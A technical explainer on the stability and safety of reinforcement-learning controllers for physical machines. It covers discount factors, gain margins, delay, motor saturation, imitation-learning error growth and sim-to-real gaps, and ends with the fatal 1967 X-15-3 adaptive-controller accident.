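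The horizon also depends on the control rate. If an engineer raises the rate from 100 to 500 Hz but leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from 1 second to 0.2 seconds. Keeping it at 1 second requires a γ of 0.998.

Starting with γ below 1 can help learning. A policy that does not stabilise the plant usually has an infinite undiscounted cost, so a learning algorithm that starts from such a policy has no finite costs to compare. In the first example, taking no action has a finite cost only if γ is below 0.69. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses discounting as a computational tool for learning a stabilising policy. De Brusse and colleagues describe raising γ in stages until it is close to 1 as a common technique, but note that a small γ can also reduce the amount of data needed.

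### What the stability theorems promise

For linear-quadratic problems with the usual assumptions, a γ close enough to 1 always gives a stable optimum. Postoyan and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear plants, with a weaker conclusion called semiglobal practical stability. In the version given in Postoyan (2021), for any range of starting states, however large, and any neighbourhood of the target, however small, there is a threshold γ*. If γ is between γ* and 1 and the computation is sufficiently accurate, the state converges to the neighbourhood from anywhere in the range. A smaller neighbourhood or a wider range may need a higher γ. Under stronger assumptions, the state converges to the target itself.

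de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to learned policies. Many researchers change the reinforcement learning objective in order to enforce stability, and de Priester and Sanfelice argue that this is often unnecessary for the deployed policy. They treat both the effect of discounting and the neural network's approximation error as bounded disturbances. They then prove that a near-optimal policy for the ordinary discounted objective steers the plant into a bounded neighbourhood of the target. The neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the approximation error goes to zero and γ then goes to one.

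This is the best answer so far to the worry that discounted learning and stability are incompatible, and it also explains why so many learned controllers work. But it cannot hold for every plant at every γ, because in the first example, which is deterministic and has an exactly optimal policy, the state leaves every bounded neighbourhood at γ = 0.6. To rely on such a theorem, an engineer has to know whether the plant, the cost and the policy meet its conditions.

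Designers can check some of the conditions for stability. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) requires the cost to reflect departures from the target, a property called detectability, which a designer can check by examining the cost. A walking reward that scores only speed and posture, for example, would not reflect a robot's slow sideways drift. The paper also requires an upper bound on J, which can come from any known policy, even a poor one.

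Gaitsgory and colleagues show how to turn such a bound into a number. Suppose that from every starting state some controller keeps the cost at step k below Mσᵏ times the lowest possible cost of the first step. Their theorem then covers the optimal policy if

γ > (M − 1) / (M − σ)

If the cost can reach five times its starting value and then shrinks by 2 per cent a step, M is 5 and σ is 0.98, so γ must exceed 0.995, which is higher than the common choice of 0.99. However, M and σ must hold from every starting state, and simulated runs can only provide estimates of them.

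Near-optimality is much harder to check. The relevant error is the extra cost of taking the policy's action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the first example at γ = 0.99, Gaitsgory and colleagues' theorem guarantees stability for errors up to about 1.2 per cent of J, while the closed loop becomes unstable at about 10 per cent. These percentages are easy to compute here because the Riccati equation gives J. For a humanoid, nobody knows J, and a learning curve that has levelled off does not show how far the policy is from optimal.

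The critic's estimate of the return cannot simply replace J either. Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie note in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) that the rewards behind such estimates may be non-smooth and unbounded both above and below, so the estimates do not directly serve as Lyapunov functions. To address this, Long and colleagues train a second network to correct the critic's estimate.

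The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, whereas real plants have noise. For randomly disturbed plants, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove practical recurrence instead, which means the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood but may leave it between visits. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) addresses the separate problem of the simulation gap. It gives stability guarantees for controllers computed on a model that differs from the plant, but leaves policies learned from data to future work.

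Even where the guarantee applies, its value depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If a network's action in the first example is always 0.01 too high, the closed loop at γ = 0.99 settles at 0.057 instead of zero. That offset is harmless if the limit is 1, but it exceeds a limit of 0.05. In *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that standard algorithms typically guarantee only practical stability and often leave the plant oscillating around its target. To fix this, they estimate a linear model near the target, solve the linear-quadratic problem for it and train the network to match the resulting K there. They also subtract the network's output at the target, so that the action there is exactly zero.

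Another approach changes the cost. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a control Lyapunov function V, which some available action can always reduce. The cost per step includes V and a penalty whenever V fails to shrink at a chosen rate. The penalty arrives immediately, so discounting does not weaken it. Under the paper's assumptions, the optimal discounted policy brings the state to the target exponentially fast from nearby starting states. However, the designer has to supply V, and finding it is the difficult part of a conventional stability proof.

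### Stable, optimal and fragile

An optimal controller that is stable may still be close to instability. Engineers measure the distance partly with the gain margin, the range of factors by which the action's effect on the plant can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. In the first example with γ = 0.99, the range is 0.53 to 5.8, so the motor could lose almost half its strength and the loop would remain stable. With γ = 0.81, just above the threshold, the lower end is 0.95, so a motor 6 per cent weaker than the simulated one would make the loop unstable.

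Those margins depend on the controller measuring the whole state. With full measurements, undiscounted linear-quadratic controllers have provably good margins, and in continuous time they tolerate any loss of up to half the action's effect. Most machines measure only part of their state, and with noise. The optimal controller for the linear version of this problem, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG), estimates the full state from the measurements and applies the optimal linear policy to the estimate. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this controller has no guaranteed margins. He constructed a two-state example in which the optimal, undiscounted controller's margins can be made as small as one likes.

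Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, repeated Doyle's example with a learned policy. They searched for a four-parameter policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. To keep the search fast, they computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, so the result shows what learning would approach with plenty of data.

| Controller | Cost | Gain margin |
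|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 |
| Learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |

With the optimal controller, an increase of less than a tenth of one per cent in the action's effect makes the closed loop unstable. The learned policy's cost is about 8 per cent worse, but its margins are wider. It tolerates an increase of about 1 per cent, which is still far less than the usual differences between two robots of the same model. The cost measures performance on one exact plant, so a controller can have a better score and a smaller margin.

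Venkataraman and Seiler recovered some robustness by adding random perturbations to the plant's input during training, but lost some performance. Domain randomisation works similarly, and the benefit of both methods depends on whether the variations in training resemble those in operation.

Learning a controller for a fragile problem also takes more data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on how far a controller learned from recorded data falls short of the optimum, once there is enough data for learning to be useful. The bound applies to any algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising linear controller, even if the controller uses a history of past measurements. It grows with the optimal controller's sensitivity to model errors. In a version of Doyle's example, one parameter, σ, sets both the sensor noise and the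 penalty on control effort, and the sensitivity grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2). Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore raises the data needed for the same shortfall about 1,000-fold, if the method of collecting the data stays the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that engineers should consider learning when they design the plant itself, and say that reinforcement learning often neglects this step in favour of black-box algorithms.

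## How does a trained controller drive a machine into danger?

Discounting can make an optimal policy unstable even when the model of the plant is perfect. On a real machine, a finished policy also meets conditions that its training left out or got wrong, such as late measurements and weaker motors. Feedback can amplify the resulting errors even if the network never changes again. (Updates during operation bring further problems.)

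### Acting on old information

Take a plant that stays where it is unless the controller moves it, and a controller that corrects 1.2 times the error it measures:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t) = −0.2 x(t)

Each correction overshoots a little, but the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. Now suppose the measurement arrives one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1)

If the error has been steady at 1, it then peaks at −1.4, 1.9 and −2.6. The controller is still correcting the old error after the plant has crossed the target, so it pushes the plant further away. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + 1.2 = 0. Both roots have magnitude √1.2, or about 1.095, so the oscillations grow by about 9.5 per cent a step.

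With a delay of d steps, this plant is stable only if the correction factor is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). This threshold is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. A controller with a smaller correction factor tolerates more delay but takes longer to remove an error. Delay mainly causes instability, which leads to a constraint violation when the growing oscillations reach a limit.

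A delay of one control step toppled a simulated four-legged robot in *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained policies to act 50 times a second without delay, then delayed their actions by 20 milliseconds. A policy trained without an energy penalty had learned a bounding gait, with all four feet off the ground for 22 to 26 per cent of the time. Under the delay, its average error in following the commanded velocity rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, and in one run the robot tipped over after about five seconds. A policy trained with the penalty had learned a trot that always kept at least one foot on the ground. Its error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second, and the robot stayed upright on the same terrain. A robot in mid-air cannot push against the ground to correct itself, so a late action disrupts its motion more.

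*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a robot arm policy that acts ten times a second. The delay from camera to command is normally about 40 milliseconds, including 5 for the network. The arm moved smoothly at that delay, although training had not included random delays. When the researchers increased the network's time to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performed much worse. If the other delays stayed the same, the total was then about 95 milliseconds, almost one full control step.

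Larger networks make the delay longer. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one computation takes about 100 milliseconds for π₀, a widely used robot model, and over 300 milliseconds for some others. These are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. They learn mostly by copying human demonstrations, but delay affects their feedback loops in the same way. To save time, they output a chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot executes while the network computes the next chunk.

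Whether a robot oscillates can depend on how it switches between chunks of actions. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) tested a successor of π₀ on a two-armed robot with 100 or 200 milliseconds added to the normal delay. Two schemes that average overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. A third scheme keeps the actions that the robot will execute while the new chunk is being computed, and generates the rest of that chunk to fit them. It lost no performance at either delay, so a controller can cope with a long delay if it is designed to account for it.

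A robot can sometimes wait while its controller computes the next motion. In *Homeward* (2026), acting on observations 0.25 seconds old cut the success of unmodified policies by 15 to 48 percentage points, because the plan started from a position the arm had already left and so repeated motion it had already made. With the paper's own method, holding the arm still for 0.25 seconds at each computation changed success by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. A robot that balances on wheels cannot pause like this, so *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) includes delays in both the observations and the wheel commands during training.

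A policy with memory may also cope better with delay. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) compares networks with and without memory, both trained with a delay of 76 milliseconds. When a further 320 milliseconds of delay was added, the network with memory still produced leg commands with an amplitude of 0.49, while those of the memoryless network shrank to 0.16. But this was an open-loop test, in which the commands did not affect the next observations, so it doesn't show whether a robot using either network would have stayed on its feet.

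### Running at the wrong rate

A policy trained at one control rate may move a machine too far at another. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulated benchmark, an arm running at 20 steps a second completes only about 17 per cent of a commanded movement before the next command arrives. The policies learn to compensate by commanding close to the maximum of 5 centimetres, which moves the arm about 0.85 centimetres. At 5 steps a second, the same command moves the arm about 3.2 centimetres, or 64 per cent of the commanded distance, and the policy receives no information that the rate has changed.

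The effect on a feedback loop resembles a sudden increase in the correction factor. If the factor is 0.6 at the trained rate, the same commands correct 0.6 × 64/17 ≈ 2.26 times the error. The limit for the undelayed plant above is 2, so the error changes sign and grows by 26 per cent at every step. The benchmark's policies lost 78 per cent of their pooled success at a quarter of the trained rate. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, fell to about 10 per cent of its normal success, and four times as much simulated time raised this only to 21 per cent. Keeping the original interval between observations raised it to 80 per cent, which suggests that most of the loss came from moving too long without a new observation.

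A policy can still work well when it runs at a higher rate than it was trained at. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes a policy that outputs a continuous path instead of separate steps. It was trained at 20 steps a second and succeeded in 94.8 per cent of runs at that rate, 93.3 per cent at 40 steps a second and 92.5 per cent at 80. The tests did not include lower rates, so they do not show how the policy would cope with longer gaps between steps.

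### Motors at their limit

An unstable plant with a limited motor has a point of no return. Take

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1

At x = 5, full effort gives a next state of 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, which just holds the plant in place. Above 5, no policy can stop the state from growing, because even full effort is too weak. From 5.1, for example, full effort gives 5.12, and the excess over 5 keeps growing by 20 per cent a step, so the state reaches 8.8 after 20 steps.

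Anything that reduces the motor's available effort moves this point closer to the target. A constant disturbance of 0.3 pushing away from the target moves it from 5 to 3.5, and a motor 20 per cent weaker moves it to 4. If the controller's first correction arrives one step late, the state must start below 4.17 for the controller to recover. A policy that lets the state reach 4.5 could therefore recover every time in the simulator and fail on a plant with any one of these differences.

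The commands alone give little warning that the machine is nearing a state it can't recover from. The policy u = −0.8x reaches the motor's limit at x = 1.25, so it sends the same command at x = 1.3, where the machine can recover easily, as at x = 6, where it can't recover at all.

In an unstable plant, saturation can therefore cause instability and then a constraint violation. If the plant is stable without control, saturation usually causes only a violation, because the machine responds too slowly to stop or turn in time. It can even limit an instability that the controller causes, as the throttle limits did for the toy car.

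A policy can learn to work around a limit that is present in training. Beňo's *Deep-RL-based Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control* uses a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it to build up speed. But if the real motor is weaker than the simulated one, the learned number of swings may not be enough.

### Errors that build up

No trained network reproduces the right action exactly. Suppose its mistakes push the plant off course by ε at every step, while the loop multiplies the existing deviation e by a:

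e(t+1) = a e(t) + ε

If a is 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10ε, but if a is 1.1, it reaches about 1,160ε after 50 steps. For a policy that acts 50 times a second and makes a one-millimetre mistake at each step, the deviation after one second is about a centimetre in the first case and more than a metre in the second. The contracting loop can at worst settle at an offset that violates a nearby limit, whereas the expanding loop is unstable and its deviation will violate any limit in the direction it grows.

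The mistakes may also grow as the plant moves away from the states in the training data. If each unit of deviation adds 0.15 to the mistake, the loop that multiplied the deviation by 0.9 at each step now multiplies it by 1.05, and after 50 steps the deviation is about 209ε and still growing. The policy is now driving the plant into states it never trained on, where its actions are less accurate, and those actions push the plant further out. Beňo notes that training often visits some states only rarely, for example because the policy has settled into a local optimum, and that a mismatch between simulator and aircraft may put the aircraft in those states.

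Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved how severely errors can grow between training and execution when a policy copies an expert. The learner receives n recordings of the expert, each H steps long, but cannot test actions on the plant. Its training error is the difference between its actions and the expert's in the states the expert visited. Its execution error is the extra cost, compared with the expert's, when the learned policy controls the plant.

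They constructed a family of problems in which the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert, and everything is smooth. A suitable algorithm can reduce the training error to about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. But for any algorithm that returns a smooth policy without memory, at least one problem in the family has

execution error ≥ C × min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, cap)

C is a constant, and the cap depends on how steep and how curved the policy is allowed to be. The result also holds when the actions include random noise, provided the noise doesn't depend on the state. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100.

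The core of the proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings. All the recorded motion is in one direction, and the learner has to guess how to respond to a deviation in the other. Call that response a. In one version of the construction, once the learner matches the expert in the recorded direction, each step multiplies the other deviation by

1.5 + a in the first plant, and −0.875 + a in the second

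The first plant is stable only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. Doing nothing (a = 0) leaves the first plant unstable, even though that plant is stable without any control. This is because the learner has copied the expert's action, which cancels the coupling between the two directions that otherwise keeps the plant stable.

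If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2ᴴ, or 1,024 after ten steps, again up to a cap. This bound applies to every algorithm and policy, including policies with memory, but the construction works only if the plant has enough state variables.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations on their difficult stable plant. As training continued, the policies controlled the plant worse, even though their error on held-out expert data, the usual measure of progress, fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the plant damped their effects. Policies that output chunks of actions did better than ordinary copying.

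These theorems describe worst cases, which better data can avoid. Ordinary copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states, for instance because its actions vary randomly. The execution error is then at most roughly a constant times H times the training error. The lower bounds also apply to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings, but not to policies that learn by trial. A policy trained in a simulator is exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes, and simulated shoves such as those of Seo and colleagues add training in recovery. This training covers only the states and physics that the simulator produces.

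### Rapidly switching actions

Many learned policies make a motor switch rapidly between strong and weak, or forward and reverse, when a steady command would do. A reward for accurate motion hardly discourages this, because the machine stays close to its target. If a policy accelerates a robot's hand at 10 metres per second squared, reversing the acceleration every 20 milliseconds, the hand moves only about a millimetre back and forth.

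The motor is affected far more, because the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. If holding a load takes 20 per cent of the maximum current, a steady command produces 4 per cent of the maximum heat. Running full current forwards 60 per cent of the time and backwards 40 per cent gives the same average push but 25 times as much heat.

Switching can also make the structure vibrate. A command that reverses every 20 milliseconds repeats 25 times a second. If part of the machine naturally vibrates at that frequency, an oscillating force moves it 1/(2ζ) times as far as a steady force of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio. For a lightly damped metal arm with ζ = 0.02, that is 25 times as far. A simulator that treats the arm as rigid would not show this vibration.

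Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with a very simple task. The policy observes its distance from a target and moves by exactly the amount it chooses, so the ideal action equals the distance. The trained policies instead behaved almost like on-off switches and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policies learn to oscillate early in training and get stuck in that local optimum.

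Their remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective. One is for a large difference between consecutive actions, and the other is for different actions in similar states. They tested it on a quadrotor drone against Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a heavily engineered reward, and against a conventional controller:

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Roughness of motor commands |
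|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Neuroflight matched the conventional controller on tracking error but drew almost three times the current. Mysore and colleagues report that its oscillations could overheat the motors or make the drone impossible to fly. CAPS cut the current by almost 80 per cent compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking was less accurate.

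Filtering the commands after training adds delay, which can destabilise the loop, although it seems an easier solution. Consider the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) again, this time well within the motor's limits. The policy u = −0.8x reduces the error to 40 per cent of its previous value at each step. With a filter that takes 90 per cent of its output from its previous output and 10 per cent from the new command, the error oscillates and grows by 3.9 per cent a step. If the filter takes more than 83 per cent from its previous output, no correction factor can make this loop stable. Mysore and colleagues tried three filters on a trained policy for their simple task. Two caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and the third led to a complete loss of control.

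The problem persists in later work. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) reports that policies transferred from simulation often send rapidly oscillating signals that can overheat and break motors, and uses penalties similar to those in CAPS. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that oscillating actions can cause safety problems in severe cases. Its method penalises both actions that differ from a prediction made at the previous state and rapid changes in the rate at which actions vary.

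Rapid switching mostly leads to violations of limits on temperature, current or vibration. The machine's position may still remain close to its target, so the loop would look stable to someone who watches only the position.

### A limit missing from the reward

If breaking a limit increases the reward, better training makes violations more likely. Suppose a reactor must stay below 120 °C, but its yield keeps rising until 135 °C, and the reward counts only yield:

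reward = 100 − 0.1 × (temperature − 135)²

The optimal policy holds the reactor at 135 °C, which is 15 degrees over the limit, even though the loop can be stable there. At 120 °C, one more degree still adds about 3 points to the reward. If the designer subtracts 1 point for each degree above 120 °C, the optimum only drops to 130 °C. A penalty of 3 points per degree lowers it to exactly 120 °C if the temperature never fluctuates.

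Real temperatures fluctuate. If they vary around the chosen value with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the temperature breaks the limit about 12 per cent of the time at the optimum for a penalty of 30 points per degree, and about 1.3 per cent of the time at the optimum for 300 points. The optimum stays close to the limit because each degree of safety margin reduces yield, and a finite penalty only determines how much violation is accepted in exchange for that yield.

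Kordos and colleagues measured what happens when training leaves out a robot's limits. Their limits covered joint torque, speed and acceleration, the tilt of the body and how fast the commands change. For each policy they report the highest share of control steps, over all joints and limits, that broke a limit:

| Training in simulation | Steps in violation |
|---|---|
| Limits left out | 53.4% |
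| Conventional reward with many penalty terms | 13.3% |
| Limits included, with penalties for breaking them | 1.9% |
| Limits included, with a chance of ending the run for breaking them | 0.50% |

The policy trained without limits made progress over rough terrain, but according to Kordos and colleagues, it did so by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, with motions that the real robot could not safely perform. Judged only by distance covered, it would have been a success. Even the version trained with penalties exceeded the torque limit of 20 newton-metres by up to 37.8 newton-metres.

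Omitting a penalty from the reward can also make the machine less stable, even if the omission doesn't directly violate any limit. The bounding gait that could not tolerate a 20-millisecond delay was trained with a reward that did not penalize energy use. That reward did not favor trotting, which uses less energy and also turned out to be more robust.

### When the simulator is wrong

The simulation gap can trigger any of these failures, because a simulator may have the wrong delay, motor strength, friction or weight. A small error in one of these values is sometimes enough. Suppose a drone's policy learned to hover with thrust equal to the drone's simulated weight, plus 20 per cent of that weight for every metre the drone is below its target height. If the real drone is 10 per cent heavier, it settles half a metre below the target, where the policy supplies the extra thrust it needs. The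 loop is stable, but the drone may hit something below it.

The outcome can be worse than a constant offset. Beňo trained a drone policy to hover at a fixed point, then tested it in a second simulation that stood in for reality, where the drone was either heavier or subject to a small constant force. The drone slowed down at first as if to hover, but then its performance deteriorated and it missed the target completely.

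Measured differences between simulators and machines can be much larger than 10 per cent. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, the simulated servo turned at no more than 2 radians per second, while the real servo reached 10. A quarter turn that takes 0.8 seconds in the simulator takes about 0.16 seconds on the robot. The researchers also had to disable the policy's output for the difference between the two wheel speeds, because it caused unintended turning on the real robot.

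A controller that scores better in simulation may perform worse on hardware. In Kordos and colleagues' simulator, the bounding policy handled harder terrain than the trotting policy, with an average level of 3.72 against 3.11. On a real robot, both succeeded in all five runs on flat ground. On a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, the bounding policy failed all five runs and the trotting policy succeeded in four. On a course with an upward ramp and one platform, the bounding policy succeeded in three runs and the trotting policy in five.

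The bounding policy had also trained under the robot's limits, and broke them in 0.86 per cent of steps in simulation. On the two real obstacle courses, it broke them in 14 and 15.7 per cent of steps. Each course had only five runs and the terrain differed from the simulation, but the trotting policy broke the limits in about 1 per cent of steps on the same courses. Kordos and colleagues think the bounding gait was probably too sensitive to timing errors, which on a real robot come from the motors, the communication and the estimation of the robot's state.

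## What changes when the controller keeps learning while it runs?

The bounding and trotting robots ran networks that were no longer learning. If learning continues on the machine, a second feedback loop forms around the control loop. The policy determines which states the plant visits, and the measurements from those states determine how the policy changes. This outer loop is usually slower because each update needs many measurements, and a bad policy controls the plant until the next update replaces it.

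In the earlier example, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u between −1 and 1, and no policy can bring x back once it exceeds 5. The policy u = −0.8x controls the plant well. If a few misleading measurements lead to an update that weakens the policy to u = −0.1x, x grows by 10 per cent a step. When the controller acts 50 times a second and updates its policy once a second, x grows from 0.05 to 5.9 before the next update, which is then too late to bring it back.

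Reinforcement learning algorithms deliver an optimal policy only in the long term, and the policies they try along the way may break the machine. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, gave this as the main reason why reinforcement learning had rarely controlled physical systems outside academia. Bad policies also spoil the data. Werner and Peherstorfer (2024), in *System stabilization with policy optimization on unstable latent manifolds*, point out that an unstable plant yields only short recordings before its motion becomes too wild to be informative, and that intermediate policies often destabilise it further.

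### Exploration is a disturbance

A learner that never varies its actions may be unable to tell two very different plants apart. Consider

plant A: x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

plant B: x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 3u(t)

Under the policy u = −0.4x, the error in both plant A and plant B is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, so the two plants produce identical recordings. But u = −1.2x would bring plant A to its target in one step and make the error in plant B grow by 60 per cent a step.

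Adding random noise to the action lets the learner distinguish plant A from plant B, because plant B reacts three times as strongly to it. The noise also disturbs the plant. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the state has a standard deviation of 0.17 in plant A and 0.5 in plant B. With a limit at 0.5 on either side of the target, normally distributed noise takes plant A over the limit in about 0.3 per cent of steps and plant B in 32 per cent. The learner has to choose the size of the noise before it has identified the plant. The same noise disturbs a sluggish loop more, producing a standard deviation of 0.71 if the loop multiplies the error by 0.99 at each step.

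Vernade and colleagues note that persistent excitation, meaning sufficiently varied signals, can conflict with keeping the plant at its target. They add that many adaptive controllers track their targets well without it because they learn only what the task requires. A safety filter can block the riskiest exploratory actions if someone has already worked out which states are safe. Vernade and colleagues describe exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together as an open problem.

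### Stabilising an unknown plant

A learner controlling an unknown plant needs data to find a stabilising policy, and the plant may move wildly before it finds one. Theorists have studied how much data the learner needs and how large this motion gets, mostly for linear plants, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + disturbance, in which the learner does not know A or B.

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study the hardest version of this problem, in which the learner gets a single uninterrupted run with no resets, no simulator and no policy known to be stabilising. They measure regret, the learner's extra cost compared with the best controller in a reference class, chosen with hindsight. For every learning algorithm there is a plant on which the regret is at least exponential in the size of the system, which includes the dimensions of the state and the action.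 This happens because the state grows while the learner is still gathering information. If the state doubles at each step and the learner needs 20 steps, the state grows to about a million times its starting value, and a quadratic cost to about a trillion times.

This lower bound holds even without disturbances and with a full-rank matrix B, so noise is not the cause. Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm that incurs roughly this cost once, at the start, and then approaches the performance of the best controller. Its average cost per step eventually falls, but a physical machine would break during the start-up.

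In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) count the measurements a learner needs instead of the control cost. The systems they study do not grow exponentially without control, but they are underactuated, with fewer actuators than states. In the main example, the states form a chain in which the action moves the last state, which moves the one before it, and so on up to the first state, which would otherwise drift. Each link passes on only a fraction μ of the push. To stabilise the first state, the learner must find out whether the second state pushes it up or down, because the two cases need feedback of opposite sign. The effect of the action is tiny by the time it reaches the first state, so noise hides it.

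The difficulty depends on the controllability index κ, the number of steps the actuators need before they can steer every state. To succeed with probability 1 − δ on every plant in the class, any algorithm needs N measurements with

N × (mean squared action) ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

With μ = 0.5, actions and noise of unit size and a 95 per cent chance of success, an index of 10 requires at least 249,000 measurements. A controller running 50 times a second collects that many in 83 minutes, but would need 165 years to collect enough for an index of 20.

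In that example the noise enters only the first state. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise that enters every state, and so reveals more about the plant, would remove the difficulty. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that it does not. They constructed pairs of unstable plants for which no single linear feedback rule can stabilise both plants in a pair. The two plants differ in one number, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of states n. With one choice of parameters and n = 10, the difference is 0.002, and telling the plants apart well enough takes about a million measurements if the actions are as large as the noise. Without control, the error in these plants triples at every step, so a real machine would fail before collecting that many measurements.

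In further simulations, the learner was given everything about the plant except one number, which it estimated by ordinary least squares before computing the optimal controller for that estimate. The amount of data needed for 90 per cent of 200 runs to produce a stabilising controller still grew exponentially with n. Even an accurate model may therefore not be accurate enough for control.

These are worst cases, and many machines avoid them. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that if the links between states are not too weak, the data needed is at most exponential in κ, so learning is easy when κ is small. A robot arm with a motor at every joint has κ = 2 near a fixed posture, however many joints it has, because each motor directly changes its joint's velocity and, through that, its position. Learning is hard for long chains of weakly connected parts. The lower bounds from Tsiamis and colleagues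 and from Zeng and colleagues also assume that the learner ends up with a fixed linear rule that uses only the current state.

A simulator with resets helps too, because the learner can then raise the discount factor in stages. Zhao, Fu and You (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Methods for Stabilizing Linear Systems*, calculate from the measured cost how far each stage can go. For the plant in the discounting example, their rule lets a learner that does nothing go straight from γ = 0.6 to its limit of 0.69. The number of simulated runs grows only quadratically with the number of states. However, Tsiamis and colleagues warn that polynomial bounds can contain plant-dependent constants that grow exponentially with the plant's dimension.

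Werner and Peherstorfer reduce the problem by learning only in the directions in which the plant is unstable. For a fluid flowing past a cylinder, these are orders of magnitude fewer than the directions needed to describe the flow in general. Standard ways of compressing the data can miss these unstable directions. In one two-state example, principal component analysis, the usual method, produced a compressed model with the correct instability, but none of the feedback gains they tried on that model stabilised the real plant.

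### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

Engineers put self-adjusting controllers on aircraft long before these theorems. In adaptive control, as this field is called, the controller usually updates a few gains while it runs, whereas in reinforcement learning it may update a whole network. A gain is a correction factor like the one in the toy car's feedback rule.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. High gains made the aircraft respond well, so the MH-96 kept raising them until its output oscillated too strongly at around half a cycle a second, where engineers expected instability to appear. Then it lowered them. Pilots rated the X-15-3 at least as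 highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

When the gains are kept close to the stability limit, a small sudden change can make the system unstable. The same rule would push the toy car's correction factor towards its stability limit of 38. At a factor of 37, if the throttle suddenly became 10 per cent more effective, the speed error would grow by 13.5 per cent a second until the rule adjusted the factor. Aircraft control surfaces also become more effective when the aircraft descends into denser air.

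On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15-3's controls during the climb. The aircraft's heading drifted, and was 15 degrees off course near its peak altitude of 81 kilometres. It then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, got out of the spin at 36 kilometres, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96 adaptive controller then began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, which prevented him from recovering. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

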